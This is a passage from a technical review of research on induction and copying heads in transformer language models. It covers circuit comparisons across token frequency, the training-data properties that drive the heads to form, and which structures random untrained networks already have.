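| Pythia-410M | 98.2% | 99.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 97.6% | 99.1% | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.9% | 99.4% | 68.9% | 86.8% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the gap between the rarest and the most common words grew from 3.5 percentage points to 17.9 when the prompt became shorter. The long prompt is easy for the larger models, which probably hides most of the difference. Pythia-160M scored more than 92% on the long prompt but 45 to 60% in the earlier study, so the choice of tokens and prompts evidently matters a great deal.

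Bayat Makou and colleagues found the circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection between the model's components and tests them one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with the signal from a prompt that has random words in place of the repeated prefix. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC discards the connection. In each of five models, the researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the four bands and three times for a control condition that sampled words according to their frequency, which produced 75 circuits in total.

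In Pythia-1.4B, most of the variation between circuits came from the search. Two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections found in either, while two from separate runs on the same band shared only 39%. The circuits for rarer words were somewhat larger in the four larger models.

The more important test was whether connections found for only one band helped only that band. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found for a single band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. This ratio was 81% in Pythia-70M and between 93% and 96% in the other three models.

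In every model above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictly shared connections and the full circuit. The strictly shared part of the circuit included previous-token and induction heads. In Pythia-1.4B, it contained all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern.

These circuits only copy a word that came after the prefix. When the researchers put the target before the prefix, Pythia-160M never predicted the target. In 94.2% of cases it predicted the word that had followed the prefix, as an ordinary induction head would.

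### How much difference the test could miss

To check that their test would detect a difference if there were one, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. Under one cue, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads disrupted only the copying rule, and removing MLP blocks disrupted only the memorised one.

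The same procedure distinguished the rules in all six models. Repeated searches for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for searches on different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between copying by attention and recall by MLP blocks, but it could still miss a subtler difference between common and rare words.

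The researchers estimate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. They found a significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model. They attribute it to the way ACDC replaces signals, because it vanished when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the three largest models gave almost no correct answers, so there was hardly any advantage to detect. When they used average values, the advantage wasn't statistically significant, though in those three models it was larger than the original, at about 5 to 7 points. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

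A replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The researchers extracted another 75 circuits and focused on the three bands where they could match word length. Connections specific to one band helped the other bands 94 to 99% as much as their own. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage (1.9 points) for the circuit's own band. Connections found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, so their larger size in the copying experiment may be specific to that task.

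The main copying comparison covers 2,812 words, less than 6% of Pythia's vocabulary. A separate analysis, which did not match lengths, tested 97 even rarer words. Circuits from the four main bands kept 85 to 100% of their accuracy on these words. The study did not include capitalised words, fragments or digits.

More fundamentally, ACDC treats each attention head as a unit. If a head's OV circuit held a separate, independently learned entry for every word, common and rare words would still pass through the same head and connections, and the circuits would transfer between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for specialisation inside components. Their results show that common and rare words use largely the same heads, but not that those heads apply the same rule with equal strength to both.

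### Why one circuit could serve rare tokens less well

The two studies are compatible. A single copying circuit could operate on every token and still fail more often on rare ones, because its output depends on the vectors it receives. If a rare token's vector is hard to distinguish from others, the QK circuit will match it less precisely and the OV circuit will raise its logit less selectively. The held-out tokens that Lazić and colleagues studied are an extreme case. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Pinto and colleagues (2024), who found that weight decay affects rare tokens disproportionately.

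Some evidence suggests that models need more layers to process rare words. Using the logit lens, Bayat Makou's group found that the model's prediction settled 61 to 72% of the way through the network for common words, compared with 78 to 90% for rare ones. The delay grew from about 6% of the network's depth in Pythia-70M to about 29% in Pythia-1.4B. Neither the length of the tokens' embedding vectors nor differences in which components the model used explained the delay, and the researchers say its cause remains unclear.

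The main experiments in these two studies don't directly test whether poorer vectors cause weaker copying of rare tokens. A direct test would require improving those tokens' vectors without changing the heads, then checking whether copying improved. The lower starting logits in the earlier example are another possible cause, and the heads might also have learned weaker rules for rare tokens.

Both studies concern copying. McDougall and colleagues' reconstruction of L10H7's attention suggested that suppression may also be uneven in strength, but it did not suggest a link with token frequency.

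### The same heads in different tasks

A general copying circuit should also be useful in more than one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* tested this in GPT-2 Medium by comparing IOI with the coloured-objects task. In the coloured-objects task, the prompt gives one worked example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model must predict the pencil's colour.

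The researchers ranked the attention heads by their effect on the answer in each task and kept the top 2%. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same in both tasks. Many of the mover heads that copied names in IOI copied colour words in the colour task. This extends the evidence on what these heads write beyond names, but only to the eight colours the task uses.

Suppression carried over less well. In IOI, the GPT-2 Medium head that contributed most to the right answer attended to the repeated name and lowered its logit. In the coloured-objects task, no head of this kind contributed significantly.

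GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers then adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave more like the IOI circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence of a shared operation than the overlap between the two circuits, because it shows that the parts interact in the same way in both tasks.

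Overlap alone could just mean that some components matter for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined this possibility in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, two of them instruction-tuned. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, then removed each circuit and measured the damage to its own task and to the other five.

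When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. The components in a circuit also depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%.

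Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse, including the one on coloured objects, did not separate a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The criticism is fair, but their own results provide little evidence about copying heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. The coloured-objects study compared only attention heads.

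Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons. The exception was IOI, where removing the task's neurons left accuracy unchanged. This would make sense if attention heads perform most of the computation for IOI, as they do in GPT-2 Small.

There is also some evidence that not every task needs copying heads. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small share essentially no heads. This makes it more likely that IOI and coloured objects share heads because both require copying. A more direct test would be to remove the 25 heads those two tasks share and measure the damage to a task that involves no copying.

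## Which properties of the training text make the heads form?

Copying heads form early in pretraining in both Pythia and OLMo, so whatever makes them form must be common in ordinary text. Repetition is the obvious candidate, because names, phrases and lines of code often recur within a document. Researchers have tested this by training models on altered text and by changing which parts of the text count towards the loss.

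In earlier work that did not use natural language, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models to label an image after a few labelled examples (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*). A model can do this by memorising which label belongs to which kind of image, or by reading the label off the examples. According to a summary of this work in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), three properties of the data favoured reading over memorising: similar items came in bursts, images within a class varied, and class membership kept changing. Only a long-tailed distribution, with a few very common labels and many rare ones, led to both abilities at once.

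In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) generated sequences of two to eight symbols from a Markov chain, which is a table giving the probability of each symbol after each other symbol. They kept replacing the table with a new random one, so memorising was useless and a model could only work out the current table from the sequence in front of it. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the models first gave every symbol equal probability, then predicted symbols by how often they had occurred in the sequence, and finally by how often they had followed the current symbol. By that last stage the models had induction heads that attended to everything that had followed the current symbol so far. This is also a sensible way to handle a long text in which one token has had several different continuations.

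Transformers evidently form induction heads when no other strategy works. But in natural text, memorising pairs of tokens also helps prediction, because "Obama" is likely to follow "Barack" in any document. It therefore isn't obvious why a model trained on natural text would also learn to copy earlier tokens.

### Repetition has to be frequent and reliable

Aoyama and colleagues trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. Most were two-layer GPT-2-style models with 50 million parameters. In one set of runs, they varied the context size (the number of tokens a model can see at once) from 4 to 2,048. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. With longer contexts, the heads formed after fewer updates and their prefix-matching scores rose more steeply.

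A longer context contains more repeated bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), but it also makes each update cover more text. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the context and batch sizes fixed and selected subsets of text that differed in how many chunks contained a repeated bigram. No induction heads formed when only 30% of chunks contained one. In the other subsets, more repetition made the scores rise faster and end higher, but had no significant effect on when the rise began.

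Some of this repetition comes from the tokeniser. If it splits "waxwing" into three tokens, each later mention of the word repeats two bigrams. Aoyama's group note that models trained on whole words might behave differently.

A repeated bigram requires two things to happen, and the researchers varied them separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that complete the pattern "A B … A", so that an induction head would have something to copy. Reliability is how often B then follows again. The group trained 60 small models on artificial text that kept the bigram statistics of real English but had set values of frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and the boundary was roughly

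$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

If 10% of tokens complete "A B … A", B has to follow about 37% of the time for the heads to form. If only 1% do, B has to follow about 89% of the time.

The total amount of repetition doesn't determine whether heads form. When frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated bigram, and heads form. When the two values are swapped, the share is still 9%, but no heads form. This is probably because a head that copies B every time A recurs would be wrong nine times out of ten when reliability is 0.1. In the fitted model, prefix-matching scores were more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

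Frequency and reliability are totals over the whole vocabulary, regardless of which tokens repeat. They predict the outcome so well that this is some evidence that the general tendency of text to repeat itself drives the learning. It is weaker evidence about the rule a head learns, because the prefix-matching score is only an average.

Repetition wasn't sufficient either. In another experiment, Aoyama's group generated text from nine artificial languages with 10,000 tokens each. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the added repetition, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some of these models showed partly induction-like behaviour on other measures. The group suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens at all if neighbouring tokens are unrelated.

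Other properties of the vocabulary mattered only near the boundary, where repetition is scarce and they can determine whether the heads form at all. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in only one of the nine languages. Its tokens depended on their neighbours, fell into categories with similar continuations, and had a long-tailed frequency distribution like that of real words. This fits the earlier result on images, where long-tailed labels also helped.

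### Predicting when the heads form

For ordinary English text, Aoyama and colleagues could predict the start of the rise from the training settings alone. If each update covers $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the number of training tokens before induction heads start to form is

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 574{,}000.$$

With $B=16$ and $C=1024$, the two powers are about 5.74 and 13.9, so $N$ is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each update covers twice as much text.

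Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for batch and context size. They repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds and got similar results.

For Pythia, which uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula puts the first rise in induction scores at about 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges's group saw the scores rise soon after 2 billion. The first rise comes before a head is strong, and Pythia has no public checkpoints between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, so the two figures are not far apart.

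The formula has no term for the text because the researchers fitted it to models trained on natural text. It gives the timing only if heads form. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, it would predict that heads form after about 9 million tokens, but they never formed in that setting.

### Which documents matter most

Statistics of a whole corpus can't show which documents contribute most to a head. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated this with influence functions, a standard method for predicting how a model would change if it gave one training sample a little more weight. Normally the method considers all of a model's weights and its loss on some test example. Chen's group considered only the weights $\theta_h$ of one head, and replaced the test loss with a score $f$ for how well the head does its job. The influence of a training sample $z$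 is then

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^{\top}\,H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}f,$$

where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample.

The gradient of $L(z)$ shows how training on the sample would move the head's weights, and the gradient of $f$ shows which movements would improve the head. The matrix $H_h$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse adjusts for the loss curving more sharply in some directions than in others. Computing the inverse exactly would take too long, so the researchers approximated it. A positive score means training on the sample should strengthen the head. The score leaves out indirect help, such as when a sample improves the previous-token head that an induction head relies on.

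To check the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads form. They removed or duplicated the samples with the highest scores, at most 10% of the total. Removing these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to an equal number of random samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads when the changes were made to their own high-scoring samples.

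The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive. They included XML and LaTeX files, code, database records and a string of repeated "Aczg". Samples that scored highly for one induction head also strengthened the others, but had much less effect on heads of other kinds.

The researchers then had a language model describe the structures in these samples and write scripts to generate new text with the same structures. Adding this text to the training data raised the 160-million-parameter model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558, even though the samples had been chosen for the 14-million-parameter model. Meaningless strings and generated templates both work, so the pattern of repetition in the text seems to matter much more than its subject.

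### Whether any of the text is necessary

High-scoring samples affected how fast the heads formed, but Chen and colleagues' results don't show that the samples were necessary, as they claim. Models trained with extra copies of the samples and models trained without them eventually reached similar induction scores. High-scoring samples from earlier or later in training worked about as well as those from the period when the heads were forming. Even when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in that period, so that the model learned nothing from them, the induction scores still rose.

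So no particular document is necessary, but repetition still might be. A random 5% of the samples should repeat phrases at about the same rate as the full set, so masking the rest should leave the frequency and reliability of repetition about the same. Deleting the most repetitive 10% lowers both, but the other 90% still contains plenty of repetition. Testing whether repetition is necessary requires preventing the model from learning from it anywhere in the text.

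Two studies left the training text unchanged but changed which tokens count towards the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) skips the loss for any token that completes a bigram already present in the context. In "Adobe Beijing … Adobe Beijing", for example, the model still receives the second "Beijing" as input but isn't trained to predict it. The method is called Hapax, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

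They trained a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings on 41.7 billion tokens, and the rule masked 31.7% of them. They also trained an ordinary model on the same data for comparison.

| | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in copying random strings, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever passed 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Choosing the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
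| Average on 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of tokens masked at random, to test whether masking damaged copying just by giving the model less to learn from. After 5,000 steps, this model copied random strings with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model, which ruled out that explanation.

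Under Hapax training, which doesn't reward copying, the model had far fewer strong induction heads, and its one high-scoring head developed gradually over about 1,800 steps instead of suddenly. The main results come from a single random seed. Two more pairs of models, trained with other seeds on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed the same contrast, with 8 and 9 strong heads under ordinary training and 1 and 2 under Hapax.

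Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used more runs but a much smaller model, with two attention layers and 3 million parameters. They measured how each token in the training text affected the heads of a trained model to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. Most of these were repeats, such as a rare biological term from its second mention onwards. Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which these tokens had zero, normal, double or quadruple weight in the loss, with four seeds for each weight.

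Giving the selected tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Double and quadruple weight made the heads form sooner and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. The number of heads also rose, from one or occasionally two at normal weight to often three at quadruple weight. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Because the effects varied with the weight, they are good evidence that training on these tokens causes the heads to form. The selected tokens don't correspond exactly to repetition, though, because the measure used to select them also contrasts repeats with word endings.

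### What masking the repeats teaches instead

These two experiments are the best evidence that induction heads depend on repetition in the text. But Hapax also penalizes copying, rather than only removing the reward for it. Its rule masks every repeated bigram, so the only tokens that count toward the loss are those that have not followed the current token before. After "A B … A", B is therefore wrong whenever the prediction counts. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, the text is just as repetitive, but its reliability is zero as far as the loss is concerned.

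The model seems to have learned not to repeat text. Its accuracy in repeating passages from Wikipedia fell during training, which Şahin and colleagues attribute to a growing incentive not to repeat. The comparison is therefore between text where copying helps prediction and text where it hurts. It remains unclear how many induction heads would form if copying neither helped nor hurt.

Some copying remained, and it partly recovered during training. The model's final accuracy on random strings was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. Near-copies may explain some of this. "National" with and without a leading space are separate tokens with very similar embeddings, so a model can still learn to copy from one to the other. When the researchers also masked repeats of similar tokens (52.5% of the text), final accuracy on random strings was 89% below the ordinary model's.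 Masking so much text must have removed other useful information too, and this model did worse than the ordinary one on most kinds of task.

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin's group tried to prevent copying by acting on the heads directly. In one attempt, they penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads. The pattern weakened, but the model still learned to copy by attending one position further along. In another, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, but new induction heads kept forming, and a 160-million-parameter model ended up with about three times as many as usual. As long as copying reduced the loss, the model learned some way to do it. No particular head or attention pattern is essential to copying, which fits the turnover of induction heads that Xu found in ordinary pretraining.

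### Copying and other uses of context

In the table's abstractive tasks, the model can't copy the answer from the question. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". The Hapax model did about as well on these tasks as the ordinary model, and did better when Şahin and colleagues made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples. When a task has only a few possible answers, an ordinary model can get some right by repeating one it has just seen.

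Models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The Hapax model scored 25.2% and the ordinarily trained model 23.0%, or 30.3% and 18.4% respectively when the answer was absent. Absolute performance was low, however, and neither of the smaller models translated more than about 12% of French words correctly.

This limits what we can conclude from another result of Chen and colleagues. When they changed the training data, induction heads and in-context learning grew stronger or weaker together, which they take as evidence that the heads are responsible for in-context learning. Like Olsson's group, they measured in-context learning by the drop in loss from early to late tokens. Şahin's group show that this measure mostly reflects copying. When they counted only tokens that an induction head could not have predicted, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared. Text that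 leads to induction heads therefore leads to the ability to copy, but other uses of context can develop largely without these heads.

### Matching a token or memorising a position

A model trained on text where copying helps prediction could still learn something narrower than an induction head. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a simple case mathematically. Each training sequence contains, in order, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, an output token, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the same trigger again. The model must then predict the output token.

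An induction head solves this by finding the earlier trigger. But if $\ell$ is always 3, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5, so the model can copy from position 5 without looking at the tokens. Both methods are perfect on the training data, but the shortcut fails when the two stretches of irrelevant tokens differ in length.

Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how varied the distances are. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with length $\ell$, the relevant quantity is

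$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 when there is a single length and about 0.27 when lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common. The model learns an induction head when $R$ is below one threshold, and it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps when $R$ is above a second threshold of similar size. Both thresholds are proportional to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of different triggers.

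The proof works by comparing two signals in the weights. Each length teaches the model a different pair of positions, so varied lengths split the positional signal into many weak parts. The rule "attend to whatever followed this trigger" is the same at every length, so its signal accumulates. The part of the attention weights that implements this rule is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{w} e_w e_w^{\top},$$

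where $e_w$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of trigger $w$ and zeros elsewhere. The sum is a table with one diagonal entry for each trigger.

The model in the proof learns many associations rather than one rule. It learns a separate entry for each trigger from sequences that contain that trigger, and a token that was never a trigger gets no entry. The entries are equal because all triggers are equally common in the training data. If some were rarer, their entries would presumably be smaller. Varied distances make the head generalise across positions, but not across tokens. The tests of generalisation changed only the distances and used the same triggers as in training, so a table of separate entries would pass them.

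The proof covers a model that differs from real ones in important ways. It has a single layer, is given the identity of the previous token, and trains each weight matrix for only one step. Its token vectors share no dimensions, whereas those in real models do, so learning to match one token could help with others. When the researchers trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, more varied distances between repeats again favoured the induction head, though the change was less sharp. Repeats in natural text occur at many different distances, so a purely positional shortcut is unlikely to explain the heads in language models.

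### The gap for suppression

All of these interventions concern copying heads and the previous-token heads they depend on. No published experiment seems to have changed the training text to find out what makes suppressing heads form. *Copying Before Suppression* tracks suppressing heads through training, but it intervenes by replacing or transplanting parts of the model, not by changing the text.

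The closest evidence is a side result of Hapax. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model and checked how each head affected the probability of the token it should have copied. Six of the ten lowered it in the Hapax model, compared with two in the ordinary model. This is what one would expect if training penalises copying, and it suggests that text with misleading repeats can produce heads that suppress repeated tokens.

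These heads may not work like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, which responds to what earlier layers predict. The Hapax model is poor at copying, so its earlier layers probably make few such predictions. Its heads may instead find the token by matching the one before it, then lower that token's logit directly. Şahin's group did not test which of the two happens. The result also doesn't explain why suppressing heads form in ordinary pretraining, which rewards copying. A more informative experiment would keep that reward and vary how often a repeated token is the wrong prediction.

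## How much of the structure exists before training?

The training text affects whether induction heads form, but it may not explain everything researchers find in a trained head. Training starts from random weights in a fixed architecture, and some of what looks like a learned rule could already be present at that point. If a measurement gives about the same result on an untrained network, that result isn't evidence that pretraining built the structure being measured.

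### What an untrained head does

Even with random weights, an attention head compares vectors and moves a weighted mix of what it reads to the current position. An untrained GPT-2 model also slightly favours repeating the current token, whichever token it is, even without the heads. The residual stream at each position still contains that position's own embedding $e_x$ at the end of the network. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed, so this adds an amount proportional to $e_x\cdot e_x$ to the current token's logit. That product is always positive, and it is about the same for every token because random vectors all have about the same length. Pythia has separate matrices, so it doesn't have this effect.

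*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that in the sequence "A B … A", the vectors at B and at the second A share no information at first. Copying a token from earlier in the text therefore takes two attention heads in sequence.

Xu found that after one training step, the head that would become Pythia-1B's strongest induction head (L4H4) gave B only as much attention as it gave a typical other position (a ratio of 1.0). The ratio rose to 3.9 after 1.1 billion tokens and 171.8 after 6.3 billion.

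He also measured how much the head's output varied across 2,000 random prompts. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs and $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, the effective number of directions the head writes in is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr).$$

After one step this number was 1.96, so the head wrote along about two directions whatever the prompt contained. An untrained head probably spreads its attention almost evenly over the 256 tokens of each prompt and so writes nearly the same average every time. After 0.5 billion tokens the number had risen to 27, so the head's output had become varied, although its attention did not yet favour B.

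### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) asked what a random network can do with suitable inputs. They froze the attention heads and MLP blocks of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding, which make up about 2.4% of the weights in the larger models.

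One of their tasks resembles induction. The model reads up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4", followed by one of the markers, and must give that marker's value. The width in the table is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

| Trained weights | Width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 100% |
| Embeddings and unembedding | 1,024 | 100% |
| Token and position embeddings only | 1,024 | 100% |
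| Unembedding only | 1,024 | 17.7% |
| All, with a running sum in place of attention | 512 | 17.7% |
| All | 16 | 12.0% |
| Embeddings and unembedding | 16 | 7.5% |

Picking one of the listed values at random would score about 13%, so the 7.5% score at width 16 is no better than chance. But the drop from 100% to 7.5% is little evidence about random weights, because a fully trained model of that width also fails.

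The result from training only the unembedding is more informative. With random input embeddings, the best output layer that training found did no better than a model that adds up everything in its input. A random network given random embeddings therefore isn't looking up the right value.

With trained embeddings, the frozen heads behaved like an induction circuit. A first-layer head attended from each value to the marker before it, and a second-layer head attended from the final marker to the matching value.

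Memorisation was much harder for models with frozen internal weights. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained models of width 128 to recall the assigned numbers. A fully trained model recalled 80.54% of them, but a frozen model recalled 4.53%. Having fewer weights to train doesn't fully explain the gap, since the frozen model also stored less information per trainable weight (0.41 bits against 2.88).

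They also trained models on simple children's stories. A frozen model of width 512 wrote mostly grammatical text and kept referring to the main character by name. Its loss was 2.64, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained model. A fully trained model of width 32 had about the same loss as the frozen one. The induction-like attention patterns come from the marker task, not from this language model.

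### Why this does not show that an untrained model copies

Zhong and Andreas attribute their results to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network transforms vectors differently depending on their direction. Training the embeddings moves the tokens into a small part of the space where the frozen weights happen to do what the task needs.

A two-dimensional example shows how this could produce matching. Suppose a frozen head scores a token with embedding $e=(x,y)$ against an earlier copy of itself as

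$$e\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}e^{\top}=x^2-y^2.$$

Suppose a head makes a token at $(1,0)$ attend to its own copies and a token at $(0,1)$ avoid them. Before training, tokens point in all directions and the scores average zero, so the head has no general tendency to match tokens with their copies. If training moves every token close to the first axis, they all attend to their own copies, even though the head's weights haven't changed. But tokens close to one axis are hard to tell apart, so a large vocabulary needs many directions in which tokens attend to their own copies, which may be why width matters so much.

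The marker task is easier than this, because the final marker is not a copy of the earlier one. Zhong and Andreas gave it a different number in the vocabulary, so that token 159, for example, asks for the value that followed token 129. A head that looked for identical tokens would find none. Let $M$ be the frozen matrix that determines how strongly the final token $q$ attends to the value after marker $m$. Training can set $e_q=e_mM^{\top}$, which gives a score of

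$$e_q M e_m^{\top}=\lVert M e_m^{\top}\rVert^2.$$

This is positive for nearly any $M$, so the embeddings can adapt to whatever the frozen heads do. The model has to learn a separate link for each of about 30 markers, and a new marker would have no partner. By the relabelling test, the model learned a short list of associations, even though its attention pattern looks like a general rule.

The 100% therefore shows that random heads can take part in recall after training on 10 million examples has fitted the embeddings to them, but not that an untrained model recalls or copies anything.

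Embedding-only training also seems limited to fairly small computations. When Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of a frozen model of width 512 to imitate smaller random transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. A single head in GPT-2 Small writes through 64 dimensions, so this method may well be unable to produce a copying rule for the model's whole vocabulary, though Zhong and Andreas did not test one.

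### Training everything except where heads look

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze less of the network. They kept only the query and key weights, which make up the QK circuit, at their random values and trained everything else. In their version of the recall task, the final token is a copy of an earlier one. The model formed induction heads and scored 97.01%, compared with 100% for a fully trained model. Its accuracy fell faster than the fully trained model's as the lists grew longer.

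They also built a model in which each position reads from the others in a fixed random pattern, regardless of the tokens. It scored 11.24%, no better than guessing among the listed values. The three models ranked in the same order on Wikipedia text, with losses of 2.78 for the fully trained model, 3.07 with frozen query and key weights, and 3.73 with the fixed pattern.

The architecture thus seems to contribute attention that depends on the tokens. The query and key weights can stay random because the rest of the network learns to shape the vectors they act on. Dong's group conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards forming specialised circuits. Their results support this as a claim about what transformers learn easily, but the circuits still formed during training.

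The particular random weights a head starts with don't seem to matter much either, since new induction heads kept forming when Şahin and colleagues reset the existing ones. When they also erased the optimiser's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head. If induction depended on a few heads with favourable starting weights, resetting those heads should have made induction rarer.

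### Features that random networks also have

A related debate concerns sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, stands for something a person can understand. To score a latent automatically, they have a language model read passages that activate it and write an explanation. The language model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activate the latent.

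In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control where a token got a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to near chance.

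The control suggests why random models score so well. Random layers scramble a token's vector in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds only to "love", for example, and such a latent is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at any depth.

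They argue that high average scores are not enough to show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained models, but they do not rule it out. They also tested only one family of models, one text dataset and one explaining model.

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) looks for concepts in the signs of a model's activations, and includes a control with random weights. It counts a concept such as "animal" as detectable if the sign of at least one dimension separates animal words from the rest of the vocabulary well enough. Nearly all of 175 concepts passed in the trained models. With random weights, none passed in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 passed in Mistral 7B. A search without predefined concepts, also with random weights, found nothing in Qwen or Gemma and a single group in Mistral, which included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The control used one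 random seed.

Nalagatla and colleagues write that Heap's result does not carry over to their method, but the two findings are compatible. In a random network, "cat" and "dog" each keep a recognisable vector, so a score that rewards single-token features will be high. But the two vectors are unrelated because training hasn't brought related words together, so a test for features that many words share finds almost nothing.

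A copying head needs to identify tokens, so recognisable token vectors are useful to it. But neither study tested whether a random network matches a token with its earlier copy or raises that token's logit.

### What the architecture rules out

Xu found that no head in the first two layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B or OLMoE was an attention sink at any checkpoint he sampled. He calls this "an architectural property, not a learned outcome".

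His data support a narrower claim. Only Pythia-1B has a checkpoint from near the start of training, and at that point no layer has any sinks. Sinks later form in other layers but not in the first two. The number of early layers without sinks varies between models. Pythia-1B never develops sinks in its first four, whereas OLMo-1B has them in its third by 264 billion tokens.

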